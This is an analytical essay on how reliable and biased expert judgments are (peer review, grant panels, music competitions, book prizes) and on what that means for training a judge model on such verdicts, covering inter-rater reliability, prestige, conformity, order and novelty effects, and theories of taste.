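Measured agreement also depends on the form of the verdict. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59 by the end of the process, but the kappa for their decisions was only 0.345. If one committee gives a paper 5.9 and another gives it 6.1, they agree closely about its merit but may still make opposite decisions. Accept/reject labels discard how close the scores were, so a trainer who has the scores should use them. Each of Amabile's judges also has the advantage of comparing all the works directly, while a referee may see only a handful of a journal's submissions.

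Bornmann and colleagues describe an Australian experiment in which a few highly expert readers each assessed all the grant proposals in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers, the reliability of their ratings of the researchers was 0.88, or about 0.63 for one reader. Researchers' track records may be easier to agree on than their projects. Still, a trainer who pays for new verdicts should probably have a few editors read everything rather than many editors read a little each.

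Shared training is harder to assess. Sculptors or poets who went through similar schools may well have similar standards. But Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members did. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found almost no agreement among 48 editors and editorial board members in management research. An editor may also choose one specialist and one generalist because they will notice different things, which lowers agreement but may improve the decision.

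### What averaging achieves

Suppose that differences in merit account for 34% of the variance in scores, as in Bornmann and colleagues' higher estimate, and that the other 66% is error. If the errors are independent, averaging three reviewers divides the error variance by three, to 22%. The reliability of the average is then 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.22), or 0.61. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. For k reviewers who each have reliability r,

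reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A trainer who works with pairwise preferences also wants to know how often the average puts two works in the right order. If merit and error both follow normal distributions, the answer is

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

This gives 50%, the same as guessing, when reliability is 0, and 100% when it is 1. The table shows the results for both of Bornmann and colleagues' estimates.

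| Reviewers averaged | Reliability, starting from 0.34 | Pairs in the right order | Reliability, starting from 0.23 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 70% | 0.23 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 78% | 0.47 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 87% | 0.75 | 83% |

The first few extra reviewers raise reliability the most, and it rises slowly after that. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the funders they studied would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but few funders could pay for that many.

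In these calculations, "merit" means whatever the reviewers respond to in common, including any bias they share. "Error" includes real differences in taste, which the formula treats as noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Imagine a judge that always knows which of two works has more of this common merit. If a trainer tests it against labels that each come from one reviewer, it will appear to be right only about 70% of the time, because the labels themselves are wrong for the other 30% of pairs. For the same reason, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) warns that low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any outside system can be expected to match them. The ceiling depends on the material:

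| Material | Reliability of one reviewer | Highest accuracy to expect on single-reviewer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.23 to 0.34 | 66% to 70% |
| Norwegian grants (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 64% to 68% |
| NIH proposals that all won funding in the end (Forscher and colleagues) | about 0.08 | 59% |

An accuracy of 65% on journal papers may therefore be much better than it looks. Under the same normal model, with a reliability of 0.34, a second human reviewer would order a pair of papers the same way as the first only 61% of the time. A judge that scores 65% would put about 78% of pairs in the right order by common merit, as good as the average of three reviewers, if its errors are unrelated to those of the reviewer who supplied the label.

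A trainer can raise the ceiling by testing on works that many experts have assessed, or by dropping pairs with close scores. If two single-reviewer scores are two standard deviations apart, the chance that they are in the right order rises from 70% to about 84%. But only about one pair in six is that far apart, and a judge that does well on those pairs may still fail on closer ones. LitBench also removed pairs with close votes from its test set, and each label came from at least ten upvotes, so its best judge's accuracy of 78% doesn't contradict a ceiling of 70% for single reviewers.

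Random errors in the labels do less harm in training than in testing. Over thousands of pairs they largely cancel, so a judge can become more accurate than the individual labels it learned from. If only a few works have many reviews, it makes sense to reserve them for the test.

### Whether the errors are independent

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. The assumption of equal reliability is often false. *wine stars and bars* notes that some wine judges are more reliable than others, although international competition rules call for simply adding up their scores. The independence assumption matters more because reviewers often talk to each other.

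Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured how discussion affects agreement among reviewers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had persuaded each other, and different panels had reached different opinions. A trainer who saw only one panel's final scores would think its members had independently reached nearly the same view.

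The 2014 NeurIPS data may show a milder version of this. If a single reviewer's reliability was 0.50 after the correction for generosity, the average scores of two independent three-reviewer committees should have had a correlation of 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard 0.55 as consistent with their model, but they compare it with the figure for one reviewer. If 0.75 is the right comparison, three reviewers provided about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The sample was small, so the true loss could be much smaller. Discussion is also only one possible cause, since reviewers on the same committee may have had similar backgrounds.

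The 2021 results fit the formula better. The two committees' average first scores had a correlation of 0.58, close to the 0.61 that the formula predicts for three reviewers with a reliability of 0.34 each. Discussion and the authors' replies then raised the correlation by only 0.01.

If a conference has kept the scores that reviewers gave before seeing each other's opinions, it is therefore better to average those. ICLR's reset 2026 scores are unusually suitable for this, once the trainer has filtered out the AI-written reviews.

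## Testing for prestige, conformity and order effects

Averaging several verdicts does not remove a bias that the reviewers share. If most reviewers are a little kinder to papers from famous laboratories, the average verdict will favor those papers too. For a trainer this is worse than random noise, because shared bias looks like agreement and so raises measured reliability.

The figures for journal referees show how much harm it can do. With a reliability of 0.34, 34% of the variance in a single reviewer's scores is common to all reviewers, and the earlier calculation treated all of it as merit. Suppose instead that 24% reflects the paper's quality and 10% its authors' prestige, and that the two are unrelated. When k reviewers score a paper, the share of the variance in their average that reflects quality is

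0.24 / (0.34 + 0.66 / k)

This share takes the place of reliability in the formula for pairs in the right order, with these results:

| Reviewers averaged | Pairs in the right order if all 0.34 is quality | Pairs in the right order if 0.10 is prestige |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 10 | 87% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% |

With unlimited reviewers the random error disappears, but 18% of pairs are still in the wrong order. If hiding the authors' names removed the prestige component and changed nothing else, seven reviewers without the names would do better than any number who could see them. Showing the names does less harm if well-known authors write better papers, since prestige is then partly a clue to quality.

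The usual test of a judge, which measures agreement with labels from single reviewers, favors a judge that has learned the reviewers' bias toward prestige. A judge that had learned only quality would score 66%, while one that had learned both quality and prestige would score 70%, so a trainer who kept the higher-scoring judge would keep the biased one. Prestige doesn't help in comparing a policy's outputs, since none of them has a famous author. But the judge can still reward features of the text that tend to go with prestige, such as expensive experiments, and a policy may learn to imitate them.

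### Prestige

The 10% figure is invented. To measure the real effect, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the reviewers for a web search and data mining conference into two groups. One group saw the authors' names and affiliations and the other did not. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and tested whether reviewers who saw the names were more likely to favour some papers over others of the same quality.

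When reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations, a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with a 30% chance of a positive score would see that chance rise to 41%, 40% and 47% respectively. These effects were equivalent to raising the blind reviewers' score by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. Papers with a female author did slightly worse when reviewers saw the names, but the difference was not statistically significant.

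These results imply a somewhat smaller bias than the one in the invented example. If the three effects are independent, and each is weighted by the number of papers it applied to, prestige contributes about a quarter as much variance as quality, compared with about two-fifths in the example (0.10 against 0.24). The ceiling for unlimited reviewers would then be about 85% instead of 82%.

Even this may overstate the bias. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that the blind scores were a poor measure of quality, since two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly. If top universities send better papers, a paper's affiliation can indicate quality that two noisy scores miss, and the analysis counts that difference as bias. In simulations without any bias, a test with an intended false alarm rate of 5% could find bias half the time or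 more. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw the names preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in a given paper. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh don't conclude that the conference was free of bias, but they recommend comparing the two groups' reviews directly, without using one group's scores to estimate quality.

An experiment that shows everyone the same paper avoids this difficulty. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, then an early-career researcher. Of the more than 3,300 people invited to review it, 821 agreed, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

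| Name shown | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

The text was identical, so better work by famous authors can't explain the gap. The laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with anonymity, and the novice's name raised it by 17. However, this was only one paper, and few pairs of papers in a real record have authors who differ in prestige as much as the laureate and the novice.

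Some measured effects are much smaller. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a review of experiments, describes a trial in which clinicians rated the same abstracts attributed to a rich country and to a poor one. The rich-country versions scored 4.5 points higher out of 100 for relevance. For strength of evidence, the difference was 1.35 points, which could have been due to chance.

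*Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982) reports the best-known experiment on prestige, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published papers by psychologists from leading departments and resubmitted them to the same journals 18 to 32 months after publication. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Three journals recognized the resubmissions. The other nine had the papers reviewed, and eight rejected them, often citing serious flaws in method.

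Boudreau's (2026) review of experiments on peer review, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, lists several explanations besides prestige. The papers had aged, the new referees may have differed from the old ones, and the institute's odd name suggests more than low status. Some referees may have recognised a paper and recommended rejection without saying why. The journals also rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each of the nine papers had independently faced that rejection rate, there would have been a 44% chance of eight or more rejections.

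But that calculation assumes that the original acceptances were unrelated to quality. If journals were as consistent as the two NeurIPS committees of 2021, each of which rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, the chance would be only about 2%. Noise of that size probably doesn't explain the result by itself. It would have helped to have a control group in which the same papers were resubmitted under names from leading departments. Peters and Ceci had planned to send rejected papers back under famous names, but had to stop after editors discovered what they were doing.

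In a 1991 experiment that Boudreau also describes, Rebecca Blank assigned about 1,500 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to reviewing with or without names. The journal accepted 14.1% of papers with visible names and 10.6% of those without. Authors from the five top-ranked departments did about equally well either way, while those from departments ranked 6 to 50 did worse without their names. Most of the estimates for these groups were imprecise. A trainer therefore can't correct a record by subtracting a standard bonus for each step up a university ranking.

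Pleskac and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing authors' names helps reviewers judge work whose quality is hard to see. They used 530 abstracts for a conference on decision-making, each reviewed both with names visible and blind. With names visible, reviewers gave higher scores to abstracts with more senior coauthors. These scores predicted eventual publication no better than the blind scores, and for accepted talks neither kind predicted the quality of the talk. The names therefore seem to have changed the scores without making them more accurate. Random disagreement between reviewers was a bigger problem. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* quotes Pleskac as saying that this variability was "by far the biggest effect we measured".

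### Conformity

Reviewers also influence each other. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty members to review 47 short research proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of made-up scores presented as other reviewers' scores. These were either all higher or all lower than the reviewer's own score, which the reviewer could then change. A small control group saw only their own scores again.

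Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of cases after seeing fake scores, and in none of the 30 control cases. All but one of the changes were towards the fake scores, usually by one point on an eight-point scale. The average shift across all the reviews, including those that didn't change, was about half a point. The reviewers were anonymous, so they had no social reason to conform, and the fake scores contained no information about the proposals. If the revised scores had decided the awards, only two of the six winners would still have won.

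Reviewers with the most-cited publication records changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than others, and women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men. The average of the final scores therefore gives extra weight to the initial opinions of reviewers who are less likely to change their scores.

Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. This could hurt risky proposals, which tend to attract both very high and very low scores. The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because reviewers who had given middling scores were about equally likely to move up or down. A later analysis, which added a second competition, found that reviewers lowered their scores by 0.75 points on average and raised them by 0.43, but Boudreau notes that a reviewer near the top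 of the scale has little room to move up. Among reviewers who started between 4 and 6, the averages were 0.62 down and 0.56 up, a difference that could easily be chance.

Real discussions may sway reviewers less than unanimous fake scores do. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak sways the rest. They selected 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, mostly borderline ones on which reviewers had disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order.

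The reviewers mostly did as asked. Those who opened the discussion had given initial scores averaging 4.03 out of 6 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. ICML accepted 21% of the positive group and 25% of the negative group, a difference that could be chance. If the first speaker had a strong influence, the positive group should have had more acceptances. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

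Discussion did bring scores closer together. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about 0.22 from an initial 1.12, while the average score hardly changed. This is consistent with the experiment on fake scores. Reviewers move towards the opinions they see, so their scores shift in one direction when the group is unanimous and towards the middle when it is divided. A trainer using ICML's post-discussion scores would therefore overestimate how much the reviewers independently agreed, but the scores wouldn't generally be too high or too low.

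Conformity distorts judgments more when people judge one after another and each sees the running total. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people chose independently, while others were in one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Visible download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. One song that came 26th of 48 among independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but luck strongly affected how the rest ranked.

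These listeners weren't professional critics, so the result applies more directly to popularity data, such as the Reddit votes behind LitBench, than to professional critique. Reddit often shows highly voted stories first, so a few early votes can bring a story many more readers. The LitBench timing rule corrects for how long a story had been available, but not for early votes gained by luck. A story with 1,000 upvotes may provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent readers would.

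### Order

The order in which a jury hears the entries can also affect its verdict. In the final of the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, 12 musicians play, two each evening for six evenings. A draw decides the order, so a fair ranking should be unrelated to it. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, found that musicians who played later in the week tended to rank higher, as did those who played second on a given evening. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, found that in the piano competition the order predicted the ranking well enough to use it to estimate how a high rank affects a pianist's later career.

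One possible cause is the compulsory concerto, a new work that the jurors don't know at the start of the week and may appreciate more as they hear it again. Jurors may also hold back their highest marks early on, in case someone better comes along. Either way, all the jurors hear the performers in the same order, so a bigger jury doesn't remove the effect.

For training, though, an order effect is less harmful than prestige, because prestige goes with particular topics, methods and styles of writing, which a judge can learn to reward. A pianist's place in the draw has nothing to do with how they play. Some early players would be ranked too low and some late ones too high, but these errors would largely cancel if the judge were trained on recordings from enough competitions. Similarly, lucky early downloads don't consistently favour one kind of song, though they make the verdict on any one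 song unreliable however many people vote.

The argument depends on work being read in random order. A literary magazine's editors may read submissions from agents first and unsolicited ones last, so any effect of order would also favor or penalize authors according to whether they have an agent. If a trainer has timestamps, it is worth checking whether scores rise or fall during a reading session and whether some kinds of work usually come first.

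### Novelty

A bias against new ideas would be especially bad in a reward, because one reason to use reinforcement learning is to find things that people haven't written. Two studies give conflicting evidence about this bias.

In a 2016 experiment by Boudreau and several colleagues, medical researchers scored short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. The organisers assigned reviewers at random from a broad pool instead of choosing the closest experts. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its medical keywords that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose with a modest amount of novelty and then fell sharply for the most novel proposals.

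Teplitskiy, Peng, Blasco and Lakhani (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, found a preference for novelty at 49 journals. They studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to physics journals, and counted a manuscript as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 6.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Journals also favoured manuscripts whose typical citations were conventional, by 16.3 points, so the most successful papers combined some unusual citations with mostly conventional ones.

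The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. The journals judged finished papers, where the authors could show that the unusual idea had worked, while the proposals were only plans. Authors may also have dropped their strangest projects before they had anything to submit. Much of the journals' preference for novelty apparently came from editors, who favoured novel papers even when reviewers' recommendations were similar. A judge trained on editorial decisions might therefore reward novelty more than one trained on reviewers' scores from the same journal.

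Neither study shows that reviewers were wrong. The most novel proposals may have scored badly because their ideas were less likely to work, and nobody can test this by making a proposal more novel while leaving its quality unchanged. The risk for a trainer is greatest with very strange ideas, because a policy can produce combinations far stranger than those in the record. If a judge has learned that very strange proposals score badly, it will push the policy back towards familiar ideas, whether or not the strange ones are good.

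### Checking a record for shared bias

Once a judge exists, the easiest way to test it for prestige bias is to give it the same paper under different names and affiliations and measure how much the score changes. The substitutes should be plausible, to avoid the problem with the Tri-Valley Center. If the score changes, the names or affiliations are affecting it, and the trainer can remove them from the judge's input.

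Removing author names from the judge's input doesn't remove prestige bias from the labels. If reviewers saw the names and scored some papers higher because of them, a judge trained on those scores can still learn which features of the text go with the higher scores. It may even infer who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which a program identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Because its input contains no names to swap, such a judge will pass the name-swapping test perfectly even if it is biased.

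A trainer can test the labels more directly for prestige effects by comparing years when a journal or conference used blind review with years when it didn't. One way is to train a separate judge on each period, have both score the same new papers, and examine the papers on which their scores differ most. If the judge trained on the unblind years consistently gives work from well-known groups higher scores than the other judge does, prestige is a likely reason.

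When a venue's results shift after it starts hiding authors' names, the new rule isn't the only possible reason, because other things change over time. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding names in 2001, and an early study found that it then published more papers with a female first author. But similar journals that still showed names had seen a similar rise, and *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* reports no gain when it compares the journal with four of them. A trainer should likewise compare any change with what happened at venues that kept their old rules.

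*Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes how IOP Publishing encouraged authors at 57 physics journals to hide their names, and introduced the policy at different times in different journals. Anonymity was voluntary, and authors with more citations were less likely to choose it, so comparing anonymous papers with named ones would mix the effect of anonymity with differences between the authors. The staggered dates allow a better comparison, between journals that had adopted the policy and journals that had not yet adopted it.

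Even compulsory blinding doesn't always hide who wrote a paper. For about 46% of the papers without names in Blank's experiment, reviewers correctly identified the author. They did so especially often for well-known authors, who matter most in a test for prestige. The difference between blind and unblind verdicts therefore probably understates the effect of a name.

Using only the scores from before the discussion also protects against conformity, and an experiment at the Academy of Finland suggests that this loses little reliability. According to Boudreau, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels assess the same 65 grant proposals. Two members of each panel scored a proposal independently, and then the panel discussed it and agreed on a final score. Agreement between the panels had a kappa of 0.23, both for the final scores and for simple averages of the earlier scores. The panels'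 final scores differed by at least two points out of six for 26% of proposals, compared with 14% for the averages, though part of that improvement is because averages are less spread out.

Early scores have disadvantages too. A reviewer who misread a proof may learn of the mistake only in the discussion, and their early score will still reflect it. Reviewers may also have heard about a paper from colleagues or online before they scored it. Early scores don't remove the influence of prestige either, since a reviewer who can see the author's name sees it before scoring.

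## Testing whether verdicts track quality or fashion

Suppose a hundred editors prefer the same story without seeing the author's name or talking to each other. They may have recognised that the story is better, or they may have learned the same taste at similar universities. In the second case, a judge trained on their verdicts would learn a fashion. Two well-known accounts of taste, one by a philosopher and one by a sociologist, favour opposite explanations and lead to different expectations about a record of verdicts.

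### Hume and Bourdieu on taste

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepts that beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind, but denies that all tastes are equal. Some people notice more in a work than others. A good critic needs good sense, sensitivity to small details, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all of these, and Hume calls the joint verdict of those who do "the true standard of taste and beauty".

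Hume illustrates sensitivity with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves that the men could detect leather and iron, but not that the wine was otherwise good. Editors can likewise correctly identify what a story contains and still misjudge its quality.

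Usually there is no hidden key to prove a critic right, so Hume relies on time. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four standards in Hume's essay: rules, the decision of actual critics, an ideal spectator, and the test of time. These would give a trainer quite different data, since rules resemble a rubric, critics' decisions resemble jury verdicts, the test of time resembles a list of books still in print, and an ideal spectator leaves no record.

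Hume considers the objection that his argument is circular, since people seem to need to know which works are good before they can tell which critics are good. He replies that a critic's qualifications are matters of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This reply works well for practice and prejudice but less well for sensitivity, because checking whether a critic notices fine qualities requires someone else who can already see them.

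Hume's own verdicts show how hard it is to tell when a question of taste is settled. He considered the essayist Joseph Addison so far above John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, that calling them equals would be like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, but few critics would now agree.

In *Distinction* (1984), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attributes taste to upbringing. In French surveys, people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed their level of education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. Bourdieu argues that understanding a work takes a learned code, which schools and cultured families pass on ("The 'eye' is a product of history reproduced by education"), and that people use the resulting tastes to mark their class.

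The code people use to judge art can change. Bourdieu cites the art historian Michael Baxandall on fifteenth-century Italy, where patrons judged paintings partly by how much expensive gold and ultramarine they contained. Painters responded by adding displays of geometry and arithmetic to please clients who measured and calculated for a living. Institutions can also raise the standing of whatever they accept. Bourdieu quotes one French critic who thought that nothing could be obscene on the stage of the country's leading theatre, and another who complained that the nudity in the musical *Hair* was not symbolic.

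The data in *Distinction* come only from France in the 1960s and 1970s, as the sociologist Elliot Weininger notes. *Changing Highbrow Taste* (Peterson and Kern, 1996) compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that people with highbrow tastes increasingly liked popular genres too, which doesn't fit the simple picture that elites reject whatever ordinary people enjoy. More fundamentally, Hume would also expect taste to follow education, because practice and comparison take time and money. Where a taste came from doesn't settle whether it is good, just as the fractures doctors see on X-rays are real even though learning to see them takes expensive training.

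The two accounts agree about some of what a record should contain and differ about the rest:

| What a trainer can measure | Expected if Hume is right | Expected if Bourdieu is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts with similar training | High | High |
| Agreement among experts from different countries, schools and classes | Still high, apart from differences of age and temperament | Lower |
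| Standing of a work after schools and critics change | Good work keeps it | It may change with them |
| Effect of a prize on later opinion | Wears off | Can last as long as the institutions that support it |

Agreement among experts with similar training doesn't show whether their verdicts track quality or fashion, and most records contain little other evidence. If a prize names its jurors, a trainer can look up their backgrounds and compare agreement within and between groups with similar training. Hume's remark that showy writing pleases at first and soon palls suggests another test. A trainer could ask editors to judge the same stories again a year later and see which kinds they rate lower than before.

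The evidence on agreement is mixed. Norwegian reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject agreed less than general panel members did, which counts against the idea that practice brings experts closer together. The Australian readers who each assessed every proposal in their subfield agreed unusually well, which fits Hume's emphasis on comparison.

### Predicting the results of research

Years after reviewers score a research proposal, anyone can compare the score with the number of papers, citations and patents that came from the work. NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. Researchers linked the scores of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to their later results.

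Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, led to papers with 18.6% fewer citations in total. Part of this gap could arise because reviewers favour applicants with strong track records, who would do well anyway. The researchers compared grants from the same review panel and year, and held constant the applicants' past publications, citations, grants, degrees and institutions. The gap shrank only to 14.8%, so the reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. For papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year, the gap was 22%.

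Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, object that NIH now rarely funds anything beyond the 20th percentile, so what matters is whether scores can distinguish between good applications. They re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant from the more-cited half is compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

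The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so a difference of ten points corresponded to about 96. The average grant in the full data received 291 citations, but the number varied widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574. The scores would therefore help a funder choosing among thousands of proposals, but would help very little in predicting which of two good proposals will do better.

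Noise in the scores probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlation between scores and later results. If a score has reliability r, its correlation with later results can't exceed √r, even if those results measure merit perfectly. Forscher and colleagues' reliability estimate of 0.2 for three NIH reviewers would allow a correlation of up to 0.45, but in Fang and colleagues' data it was about 0.09. The rest of the gap could come from luck in research, the defects of citations as a measure of quality, or mistakes that reviewers share. Only shared mistakes would be a reason to distrust the reviewers' common opinion, and the data can't separate them from the other two causes.

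Conference papers give similar results. Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying the best ones.

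The NIH data seem to show the reverse. Scores and results were most closely related among the best-scoring grants, and after the researchers adjusted for applicants' track records, grants with better scores did not produce fewer little-cited papers. But NIH had already rejected most of the weak applications, so few were left to test whether scores can identify them.

### Verdicts that cause their own success

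These comparisons are harder to interpret when the verdict itself affects the outcome. A paper in a famous journal gets more readers, and some of them will cite it.

Suppose an editor chooses between equally good papers by tossing a coin. If publication in the editor's journal doubles a paper's citations, and the natural logarithm of citations otherwise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the accepted paper will have more citations than the rejected one in about 69% of pairs. A trainer who used citations to check the editor's decisions would wrongly conclude that the editor had fairly good judgment.

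Comparing funded grants only with other funded grants, as in the NIH data, removes most of this problem because every project got money. But Fang and colleagues point out that NIH sometimes funds applications whose scores would normally be too poor, and often cuts their budgets. Some grants with poor scores may therefore have produced less because they had less to spend.

For journals, a trainer can compare a rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it, since they all share that journal's prestige. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received, on average, only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. This is good evidence that the original editors and reviewers could predict citations, but not quite evidence that they recognised quality, since preferring popular topics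 could have produced the same result.

Comparisons between journals are weaker evidence. The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (JASSS) rejected many manuscripts that later appeared in other journals, 57% of them in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. According to *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, only 38% of the papers in those higher-impact journals received more citations than the average JASSS article of the same year. This doesn't show that the JASSS reviewers chose well, because most papers in JASSS itself probably fell below that average too. A few heavily cited papers pull up the average of almost any journal.

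The same kind of check makes a famous failure look less dramatic. Researchers followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* or *The Lancet*. These three journals published 62 of them, and other journals published 757 of the rest. The three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers. But they had published only 7.6% of the 819 papers that eventually appeared, and if they had picked their 62 at random from those 819, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time.

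Overall, manuscripts with more enthusiastic reviews later received more citations, so the reviewers did better than chance. But they seem to have been poor at spotting the most extreme successes, especially since publication in *The Lancet* should have boosted any accepted paper's citations.

In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) studied submissions to four leading economics journals. They used differences in editors' leniency to help separate the effect of publication on citations from the merit of the paper. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations even after this adjustment, and editors followed them closely. Among papers with equally good recommendations, those by prolific authors received more citations. Referees therefore either held these authors to a higher standard or correctly ignored citations that the authors' fame would bring. The first explanation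 would be a bias against established authors, the opposite of the prestige bias found in other experiments. Citation counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

To measure how much a verdict affects later success, a researcher needs something that changes the verdict without changing the work. The Queen Elisabeth piano competition has one, because the order of play is drawn at random and affects the rankings. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) describes how to use the draw.

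Suppose, using invented numbers, that finalists with an unlucky draw rank two places lower on average than the others and later appear in 0.3 fewer record catalogues. The two groups are equally talented on average, so the lower rank must have caused the loss, at a rate of 0.15 catalogues per place. If each place goes with a difference of 0.20 catalogues among all finalists, then three-quarters of the link between rank and success comes from the rank itself, leaving only a quarter for the jury's ability to recognise talent.

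Ginsburgh and van Ours applied this method to 132 finalists from 11 competitions and found that a high rank helped a pianist's later career regardless of talent. Their measures of success included ratings by 12 music critics, so even expert opinion years later may partly reflect the original ranking. The draw is a convincing source of chance variation, but the researchers also used the pianists' gender in the same way, which is harder to defend because gender can affect a career independently of the jury.

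Winning a prize can also lower people's opinion of a work. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared 38,817 readers' reviews of 64 books that had won or been finalists for major prizes. After the announcement, the winners attracted more readers, but their ratings fell more than those of the losing finalists. The losing finalists show roughly what would have happened to the winners' ratings without the prize. Prizes probably lower ratings by attracting readers who would not normally choose that kind of book.

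Checking a jury's decisions against readership would therefore make its judgment look better than it is, while checking them against readers' ratings after the prize would make it look worse. Ratings from before the announcement avoid both errors, if the shortlist hadn't already changed who was reading the books. For experimental research, replication by other laboratories is a better check, because publication in a famous journal doesn't affect whether a result is true.

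### Prizes and later reputation

Later opinion is usually the only check on a verdict about a film or novel. Ginsburgh compared the winners of the Academy Award for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the greatest films, all published in the late 1990s. Of the 31 winners, 20 appear on at least one list and only eight appear on all three. In 18 of the 31 years, the winner was not the film that now has the highest standing. *Singin' in the Rain* is on all three lists but was not nominated for best picture. The award that year went to *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of them.

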